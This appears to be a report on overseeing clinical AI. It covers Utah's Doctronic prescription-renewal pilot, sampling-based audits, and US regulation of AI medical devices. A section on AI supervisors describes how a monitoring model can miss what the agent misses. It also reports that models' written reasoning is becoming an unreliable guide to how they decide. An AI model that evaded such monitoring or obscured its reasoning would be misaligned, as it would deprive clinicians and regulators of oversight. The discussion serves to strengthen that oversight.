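When a doctor turns down an AI's recommendation, the patient may avoid a mistake and the hospital gets a record of the disagreement. The override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject, comes from these records. Second readings of scans and audits of disagreements between clinicians and software provide similar evidence. When no clinician sees the case, none of this evidence is produced, and a wrong decision looks the same as a right one in the records, at least until the patient gets ill.

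### Rereading what the software has cleared

Chest X-rays offer a simple example of what can replace this evidence. Many are normal, and radiologists in the UK have debated whether software could report the normal ones by itself. Under the usual proposal, the software reports an X-ray only when it calculates a very low chance that anything is wrong, and sends the rest to a person. The worst error is then clearing an X-ray that shows a tumour. Radiologists can't find such mistakes by reading the X-rays sent to them, so they have to read a random sample of the cleared ones too.

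Random review estimates how often the software is wrong, but it does little for most of the patients already harmed. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays a year and radiologists reread a random 1,000 of them, mixed in with their ordinary work so they don't know which ones the software cleared. If they find three missed tumours, there are probably about 30 among all 10,000, although with such small numbers there could be as few as 6 or nearly 90. The hospital can call back the three patients, but it doesn't know who the others are.

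When a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer, staff can also check whether the software cleared an earlier X-ray. This catches some errors that the sample missed, but only months later, and only if the patient comes back to the same hospital.

An AI's prescription is harder to recheck than its reading of an X-ray. A radiologist who rereads the X-ray has the same image the software analyzed and can spot what it missed. Someone who reviews the prescription may have only what the patient chose to mention, and the patient may already have been taking the drug for weeks.

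### How Utah's prescribing agent works

The agent mentioned earlier that renews prescriptions in Utah belongs to a company called Doctronic. State rules would normally forbid an AI agent from renewing prescriptions, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for one company for a limited time if the regulator of that field agrees. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, is the final version that all parties signed in October 2025. Patients have been able to use the service since January 2026.

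A patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with data from Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. The patient then reports whether the drug is working and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if Surescripts has a newer dose on record, it passes the case to a physician. It isn't allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

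The agreement reduces human review in three stages. Physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to a physician.

The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the count of 250 now applies separately to each group of medicines, and the office must approve the move to the second stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in the second stage, but under the signed agreement, physicians review all of them.

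Every renewal carries a physician's name, but after the first stage that physician may never have looked at the case. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to act against physicians whose only role in a renewal is being its named prescriber. The last professional to handle each case is the pharmacist, who knows that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. From the second stage onwards, Doctronic must track how often pharmacists make these referrals, which is the closest remaining measure to an override rate. But a pharmacist usually has the patient's drug history and no blood results, so pharmacists will also miss some errors.

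### What the company has to report

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and what patients complained about, with excerpts from a random sample of cases. If the company learns that a renewal harmed a patient, it must also report the harm.

That last condition matters a lot. A woman might keep renewing a blood pressure drug while her kidneys get worse, and end up in hospital. The hospital would have no particular reason to tell Doctronic. Her own doctor may not know about the renewals, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic does send its refill data to Surescripts, so a doctor who looked there could find out.

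About three months into the pilot, the state announced in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. This is reassuring about quick, obvious harms, such as an allergic reaction, but it is little evidence against slow ones. The state could look for those by matching the list of renewals against hospital records or insurance claims. The agreement promises a yearly review of "clinical outcomes" in the third stage but doesn't explain where the data would come from.

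### The medical board's demand and the state's reply

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter to the AI office demanding that the pilot be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Its main clinical argument was that every refill requires a fresh assessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without one may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

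The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory.

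The reply is a good argument against immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's larger worry about what happens once physicians stop approving each case. The quality of care while doctors check every case is little evidence of what it will be when they check a tenth of them.

The board was also right that it lacked influence. Under the agreement, the AI office's director can give written approval for changes to the company's plan after consulting the licensing division. The board has no vote on adding drugs or moving to the next stage. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs it, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the message had been "Yes this is going on. And no, you don’t have a say in it". The newspaper also reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board in June to urge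 strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

Relations have improved since then. The board now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on new proposals, and the office has promised outside clinical and technical reviews of future applications. These changes let doctors give their views, but the AI office and the licensing division still decide.

### Blood tests the AI doesn't have

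The two sides also disagree about what the AI should be compared with. The board compares it with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compares it with a covering clinician who works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests, which is what often happens. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of some drugs using only the pharmacy's records.

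The memo acknowledges the weakness of this comparison. Full health records contain kidney function, blood pressure trends and new diagnoses that a patient may not mention, and Surescripts doesn't reliably contain any of these. This information matters most for people with long-term illnesses, the people the pilot serves. An emergency doctor may also lack the records, but can at least examine the patient.

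The office considered requiring patients to give access to their health records or have a free video visit before a renewal. It decided that Doctronic should only have to recommend one or the other, and record the patient's reason for declining. By one estimate in the memo, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people who would benefit most. Stopping a needed drug is also dangerous. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, though slow renewals can account for only some of those deaths.

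One of the office's reasons is wrong, because the list of about 190 drugs includes some that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office claims in its memo that the list leaves these drugs out, so full records would add little safety. But it also recommends that patients have blood results on file for the diuretic chlorthalidone and for blood thinners such as apixaban, which are on the list. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

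The proposed safeguards for these drugs are sensible. They include questions about bleeding before each refill of a blood thinner, and a physician visit at about 90 days. The office has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous ones, and the headache drug butalbital. The memo also includes a request that Doctronic delete a clause in its terms of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

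### Results so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to state figures reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged almost a third of these referrals overcautious.

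Doctronic prefers to quote a figure of 97%. Fierce Healthcare explained that a second physician reviewed the cases the first had not approved, and that the 97% counts every case either of them approved. This could only raise the figure, because nobody reviewed the approvals again. If second physicians had checked those too and rejected, say, one in ten, both physicians would have approved about 82% of cases. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though this doesn't mean they were wrong.

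*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises later figures, covering January to September, that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter at most, compared with 72% in the earlier figures. The two percentages may have different denominators, for instance if many requests ended at the identity check before the AI made any clinical decision. If only completed renewals count towards the first stage, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250 by the end of September.

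Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state. The reviewed renewals included 13 with safety concerns in which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 came from the completed renewals, they make up at least 2% of them. Their severity is unclear. In the spring, the state said the disagreements it had received carried no more than minor-to-moderate risk, based on ratings the company supplied. Even so, the 13 cases are a stronger reason for caution than the 97% figure is for confidence.

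The agreement's original 12 months ended in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

### Acne treatment and other pilots

In October 2026, Utah let an AI issue new prescriptions for the first time. Nolla Health's system diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

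The AI office's FAQ describes somewhat different stages, with two physicians approving each prescription at first and a monthly audit of at least 10% at the end. To leave the first stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" (rules that force the AI to halt). Nolla's AI must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. It may not prescribe pills.

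The prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed were much more willing to let AI renew low-risk drugs than start new ones. That makes sense as a general rule, because a new prescription requires a diagnosis. But the drug and the patient may matter more than whether the prescription is new. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, while a wrongly chosen acne cream usually causes just a rash.

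Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have pilots that renew existing prescriptions. Legion's covers psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes phased audits that start with the pilot's first 250 requests. A fifth pilot, run by Expect Fitness, provides care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists it among three that the state added by early October. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asks for help with about 40 more proposals, which is more than ten volunteers could review carefully.

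### What 250 good cases can rule out

Suppose physicians check an AI's first 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The AI could still make serious errors at a low rate, with none happening to occur in those 250 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest error rate that the results don't rule out at 95% confidence.

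| Cases checked, with no serious errors | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors this would mean in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The first two rows correspond to the first stages for Nolla and Doctronic, and the third to Doctronic's first two stages combined. A perfect record in these stages therefore rules out an AI that is often dangerous, but not one that seriously harms one patient in 100. That rate might be tolerable for acne creams, where few errors are serious, but it would be alarming for blood thinners.

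These figures also depend on the first cases resembling the later ones. Under the original rule of 250 patients in total, the AI could have moved on after an average of one to two patients per drug. Counting each group separately is much better, but a group of heart drugs could still reach 250 patients almost entirely through statins, which are fairly safe, before the AI had handled many of the riskier drugs.

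Sampling in the last stage has a similar weakness. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, 10,000 renewals will contain about ten. A 10% sample has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a 5% sample, which the Doctronic agreement also allows, has a 61% chance. If reviewers miss half of the errors they see, they have a 61% chance of finding none in a 10% sample.

Better sampling can help without adding work. If 300 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners, a random 10% includes only about 30 of them. Physicians could instead check all 300 and a random 700 of the rest. They would then catch many more of the errors most likely to kill someone, and they could still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of all renewals.

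Physicians in the first stage may also become less careful after approving 200 sensible renewals in a row. A regulator could test this by planting requests that should clearly be refused, such as one from a patient whose answers describe internal bleeding, and counting how many the physicians stop. If they catch only half, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 2.4% even if the physicians found none in 250 cases.

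### Why agreement with doctors isn't enough

In Utah, physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could both approve the drug, and the case would count as an agreement. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, make a similar point about the AI's safety rules, which "cannot escalate on data the system does not see". In a better test, reviewers would read the patient's full record and decide whether they would still renew the drug.

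According to the state's slides, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors, which counts in the AI's favour. But two doctors can agree and both be wrong if they are missing the same blood test.

Even if every renewal were correct, patients might not be better off. The slower process sometimes brought them in to see a doctor, who might notice something else. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it’s appropriate now," Smith told the Associated Press, as Nonalgorithmic reports. But patients who would have run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment could benefit greatly. We can't tell from the agreement rate which effect is larger.

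To find out whether patients benefit, the state would need a comparison group. It could randomly offer some eligible patients renewal by AI and others help getting an ordinary renewal, then compare how often they ran out of medicine, missed a blood test or went to hospital. The AI office acknowledged in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefit and planned to measure most outcomes in later stages. It also noted in its May memo that patients who choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. Physicians will have stepped back by the later stages, so under the current plan the state would widen the AI's autonomy before it knows whether patients benefit.

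### When should the AI get more freedom, or less?

An AI's good record on one task may be little evidence of how it will do on the next. An AI that is good at asking whether a blood pressure drug still works may be bad at noticing that someone on an antidepressant has become suicidal. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thinks most of the drugs in the pilot are low risk but warns about scope creep. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she describes how approval of one use of AI soon leads to much wider use than anyone had planned. Pavelle has said Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe.

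A change to the software can have the same effect. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals overcautious. At the five-month rates, the AI refers 280 of every 1,000 cases, about 87 of them needlessly. After tuning, it might approve most of the 87, but it might also approve some of the 193 that needed a doctor. The newly approved cases would all be ones the AI would previously have referred as doubtful, so the earlier record of good approvals would include no cases like them.

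Doctronic also has a financial reason to refer fewer patients. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whom the AI doesn't clear can get a free video visit, which takes a physician's time at Doctronic's expense. According to the FAQ, companies gain nothing under the agreements by referring fewer cases, but that is hard to reconcile with the free visits. Regular updates are expected under the Doctronic agreement, which does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update.

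After an update, physicians should again approve decisions in advance, at least for the kinds of cases the update affects, until the new version has its own track record. Replaying old cases would show which decisions had changed. A minor update might need only a few dozen checks, while a new underlying model should probably go back to the first stage.

Clear pass marks also help. The Doctronic agreement lists agreement rates among its measures but sets no minimum. The 95% minimum in the newer rules is an improvement, though a weak one by itself. An AI that scored 95 out of 100 might have a true agreement rate of about 90%, and the five disagreements could be trivial or fatal. The ban on missed hard stops probably protects patients more. The FAQ also makes a useful promise that missing a target stops a company's progress rather than merely delaying it. (The British commission on AI regulation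 has proposed staged authorisation too.)

Utah's newest rules for withdrawing an AI's autonomy are stronger than its first ones. In pilots such as Nolla's, a company must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. The Doctronic agreement, as signed in 2025, has no automatic trigger. The office can end it at any time for any reason, but someone has to make that decision, and the company may argue that a single case proves nothing.

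Even one serious error in a sample of 1,000 is informative. It is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in 200, so returning to full review makes sense until someone has found the cause. But a service that handles 10,000 renewals a month and has kept just enough doctors to check 1,000 can't suddenly check them all, and its patients might run out of medicine. Before the state allows a company to expand, it should make the company show that it could return to full review, or limit the company to the number of patients its doctors could handle.

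Some would go further and treat the AI more like a doctor. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted by TechTarget, wants a licensing system with common standards for when an AI is ready to practise. Utah's slides suggest something similar, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring after an FDA evaluation. The FDA keeps its own powers over medical devices throughout these pilots. The comparison with doctors is helpful only up to a point, because an AI's maker can replace the model for every patient overnight, a far more abrupt change than a doctor undergoes after qualifying.

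### Can another AI do the checking?

An AI supervisor can review every case, which no affordable team of doctors could do. Doctronic's plan already includes a language model that reviews all conversations with patients and a monitoring system that sends alerts about dangerous drug combinations and other urgent problems.

In the earlier example, 10,000 renewals included ten serious errors. If a supervisor catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of good renewals, physicians would read about 208 flagged cases and find eight of the errors. If they instead read 1,000 cases chosen at random, they would find one error on average. A supervisor that checks prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy could also prevent the harm, which a later audit can't do.

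But the supervisor may make the same mistakes as the AI it supervises. Suppose six of the ten errors happened because the patient left out something important. A supervisor that reads only the conversation can't catch those, so it would find about three of the ten. Few alerts would go off, and the company might conclude that the system was very safe. Stanford's five checking models had the same weakness with brain scans. The danger is greater if the agent and its supervisor use the same underlying model, because one bad update could affect both at once.

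Nobody can safely rely on the agent's own account of its decisions either, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers.

The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, is funding research on the idea. Its ADVOCATE programme, which Pavelle mentioned to Fierce Healthcare, aims to build AI agents that manage heart disease and a separate agent to supervise them. ADVOCATE is still a development programme, so we can't yet learn from it how many errors such a supervisor would miss in ordinary care.

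A supervisor should use a different model from the system it checks, as should an automated grader of free text. It should also come from another company and have access to other data, such as lab results and hospital admissions. Doctronic describes its monitor as proprietary, so for now the company is largely checking its own work. Someone outside the company should test the supervisor with planted errors, and doctors should keep reading a random sample of the cases it clears. It also seems wise to let the supervisor stop a prescription or pause the agent on its own, but to let only people outside the company decide whether to give the agent more freedom.

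## Which bodies are responsible in the United States?

In the United States, the duty to check a system depends mainly on its legal category. Two risk scores could do patients equal harm if they failed, yet one may have no regulator because it doesn't count as a medical device.

| Kind of system | Who must monitor it | Who receives reports of harm | Who can order a change | Must anyone check that patients benefit? |
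|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-regulated device | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and the FDA | The FDA | Only if the FDA requires a study that measures it |
| Decision support outside device law | Nobody, under device law | Nobody has to | The hospital can stop using it | No |
| Hospital-built model | The hospital, mostly by its own choice | The hospital's own committees | The hospital | No |
| Insurer's tool | The insurer, in some states | Medicare or state regulators, through appeals, complaints and audits | Medicare or the state | No |
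| Consumer chatbot | The company, if the product is a device | The FDA, if the product is a device | The FDA for devices, and consumer-protection agencies for deceptive conduct | No |

State waivers such as Utah's add reporting duties for a handful of companies. As the last column shows, nobody had to collect evidence on patients' outcomes for most authorised devices, which helps explain why Abulibdeh and colleagues found so few devices with such evidence.

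### Which software counts as a device?

Software is generally a medical device in US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts from this definition software for running a health facility, keeping patient records, storing or displaying certain data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. The Act also exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and this exemption matters most for clinical AI.

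Clinical decision support software must meet four conditions to fall outside device law, according to *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or similar material. It must support a health professional rather than a patient. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, and the maker must not intend anyone to rely mainly on the software.

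The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of several options was a device. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate. It gives examples of "clinically appropriate" but doesn't define it. So a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can give the doctor one answer without FDA review. A tool that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours stays under FDA oversight. Software that reads a scan is still a device, but software that reads the radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis may not need review.

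All this relies on clinicians to catch errors, but a clinician who can review a recommendation may not do so. The 2022 guidance discussed automation bias, and the new version leaves that discussion out. However, doctors have used printed risk tables for decades without a regulator checking each one, and the FDA could not review every calculator in every hospital.

This system is poorly suited to models that hospitals build for themselves. Federal rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make a device solely for their own practice. The exemption's drafters probably did not anticipate a health system that runs its own algorithms 10,000 times a week, as the Mayo Clinic does.

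Consumer chatbots can't use the decision-support exception, because their users are not health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that software for patients or caregivers remains subject to the agency's digital health policies if it meets the definition of a device. But that definition depends on what the maker intends, so a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and disclaims any role in diagnosis may not meet it, even if millions of people ask the chatbot for a diagnosis. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue over misleading claims, but they don't routinely test the medical advice chatbots give.

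As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March it gave "breakthrough" status to a generative AI application for patients from the company RecovryAI. This status speeds up development and review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

### What the FDA can require after a device goes on sale

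Suppose a device that looks for lung tumours on scans starts to miss small ones after an update. The FDA has several ways to find out and respond, but most depend on someone outside the agency noticing the problem first.

The first is the adverse-event report. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Before anyone reports the lung software, a doctor who diagnoses advanced cancer a year later has to look up the old scan, learn that AI helped to read it and suspect the AI. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death,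 but none for drift or for patients who differ from the training data.

Manufacturers must also run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring a product. Since 2 February 2026 the FDA's rule has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The manufacturer has to gather feedback, investigate complaints, deal with products that fail to meet their specification and correct the causes. FDA inspectors can check the records. But the standard covers every kind of device, from syringes to software. It doesn't require a manufacturer to measure sensitivity each quarter or set a limit on how far sensitivity may fall.

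Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order the manufacturers of certain moderate- or high-risk devices to collect data on them after sale, for instance if a device's failure would probably have serious consequences for health. The agency can attach similar conditions when it approves a high-risk device. An order could require the lung software's manufacturer to follow patients whose scans the software had cleared and count the missed tumours. However, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the FDA says its authority here is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

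If the danger is serious enough, the FDA can order a recall, though companies start most recalls themselves. A software recall may simply mean issuing a corrected version. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, of which 60 were associated with 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The system therefore catches some faults, often early, but recall figures don't show whether the other 890 devices were sound or whether nobody had looked closely enough to find a fault.

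The FDA has wanted to look for problems itself instead of waiting for reports, but progress has been slow. In 2024, *FDA Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices*, a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, found that the FDA planned to begin this active surveillance with two devices.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer usually needs new FDA permission before making a significant change to a device. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that should learn from new data. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the manufacturer get future changes approved in advance.

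Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts: a description of the modifications the manufacturer expects to make, the methods for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application. The manufacturer can't use a plan to let a device keep learning without limits, give it a new medical purpose or replace its model with any other it chooses.

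For example, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, used a plan in its original authorisation to introduce a new version, as *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes. The new version had to reach the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the old one. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups. These are good safeguards against a bad update, but they don't show whether the software gets worse between updates or whether patients are better off.

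Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023, and the FDA didn't finalise its guidance on them until December 2024, so the share may rise. Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to wider use haven't been identified.

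The other 95% of devices can also change. A manufacturer doesn't need a new application if it judges that a change couldn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and it keeps the reasoning in its own files. Hospitals may therefore know least about the updates that no plan covers.

The public also gets incomplete information about the plans that do exist. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary include the planned modifications, the testing methods, the performance each change must achieve and how users will hear about it, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Dabek's team looked for four similar elements, and Eglovitch (2026) reports the results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

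| What the public information reported | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| A list of modifications | 90% |
| A protocol for making and testing them | 83% |
| A plan for notifying users | 74% |
| An assessment of their impact | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, and 30% used direct correspondence, with many using more than one method. A radiologist is unlikely to reread the instructions of software that has worked for a year, so a hospital that wants to rerun its own test cases after each update should ask for direct notice in the contract.

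### What the FDA is considering

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in ordinary care and how to detect, assess and mitigate changes over time (FDA, 2025). The request created no new duties and was open for comment until 1 December. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises its questions, which covered performance measures, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

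Congress has also told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. This question becomes urgent with generative AI, on which the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions in August 2026. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA paper proposes rating a device's risk on two scales, one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be and one for what the device does. The second scale runs from giving information, through directing or taking action under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously.

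The paper's approach is modeled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests, then have to be shown to work on real or simulated patients, and be re-examined periodically after release. Clinicians might review samples of its work, much as physicians do in Utah. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

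That could get useful tools to patients sooner, and some problems appear only in ordinary use. But it is worthwhile for patients only if the monitoring happens and the FDA can act on the results. Lenz notes that the paper doesn't address whether its proposals fall within existing law, and that the monitoring ideas may need new powers. If the FDA relaxed its tests first and Congress never granted those powers, patients would face more uncertainty and get little in return.

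The FDA is still developing its guidance on medical AI. Its priorities for the year to September 2027 include finalising guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025, and writing a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance of this kind only makes recommendations, which manufacturers don't have to follow.

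### ECRI's contract and its error reports

ECRI is an American non-profit that evaluates medical devices and investigates safety problems. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan to recruit hospitals to a Clinical AI Advisory Group, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so the dashboards are some way off. Yesil describes a "nationwide surveillance system", which sounds more ambitious than what ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described at a conference in November. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he spoke of helping to develop a framework and gave no timetable,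 contract value or names of hospitals.

The project could still fill a gap, because pooled data would reveal a bad software release quickly and public results would help hospitals that can't run their own tests. Its usefulness depends a lot on which hospitals join. Volunteers will probably be hospitals that already monitor their AI well, and a device may perform better there than at a rural hospital where nobody has adjusted its threshold. ECRI can't make a hospital take part. It also can't force a manufacturer to fix or withdraw a product, which only the FDA could do, using powers it already has.

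ECRI also runs a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology. The network dates from 1972 and now explicitly accepts reports about AI. Staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard. Unlike the FDA's system, the network accepts reports about scribes and chatbots as readily as reports about devices, and it accepts reports of errors that someone caught in time. Schabacker said in November that reports about AI had begun to arrive.

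Reports can show that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many uses went unreported. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. But if a third of these people don't know whether they have seen an AI error, a system that relies on them to report errors will miss many.

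### Rules for health records and hospitals

The most useful federal rule for decision support outside device law required disclosure, and the government is now removing it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the record software that hospitals use. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. These included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

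ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 that eliminates the model cards. The rule takes effect in stages between late December and 1 January. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and in the end dropped 14, but it kept its proposal to remove the model cards. ONC says the rule is meant to reduce the burden on developers and healthcare providers. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion.

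Model cards were more useful to the people choosing or checking a tool than to busy nurses, who had little reason to open one. They never proved that a tool worked at a particular hospital. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that health systems can't compare even basic facts about the dozens of sepsis models on sale, such as whether a model relies on antibiotic orders and so warns too late. Large hospitals can still demand these facts in their contracts, but small ones will depend on vendors continuing to publish them.

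Other rules and guidance for hospitals cover only part of the problem. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends local monitoring, checks for bias and confidential reporting of safety events. It was issued as voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it without failing an accreditation standard. A 2024 federal civil-rights rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It did not require them to check whether the tools work.

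### Medicare and state rules for insurers

The FDA doesn't review software that helps an insurer decide what to pay for, so Medicare and the states set the rules. Medicare Advantage plans must assess each patient's circumstances, and a physician or another qualified professional must review any refusal made on medical grounds. In 2024 Medicare officials clarified that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

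Several states have passed similar laws. A California law that took effect in January 2025 reserves such refusals for licensed clinicians, requires insurers to review their AI tools periodically for accuracy and reliability, and lets regulators inspect the tools. Maryland followed later that year with a law that calls for a review at least every quarter. But state insurance laws mostly don't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and these plans cover most Americans with insurance through a job.

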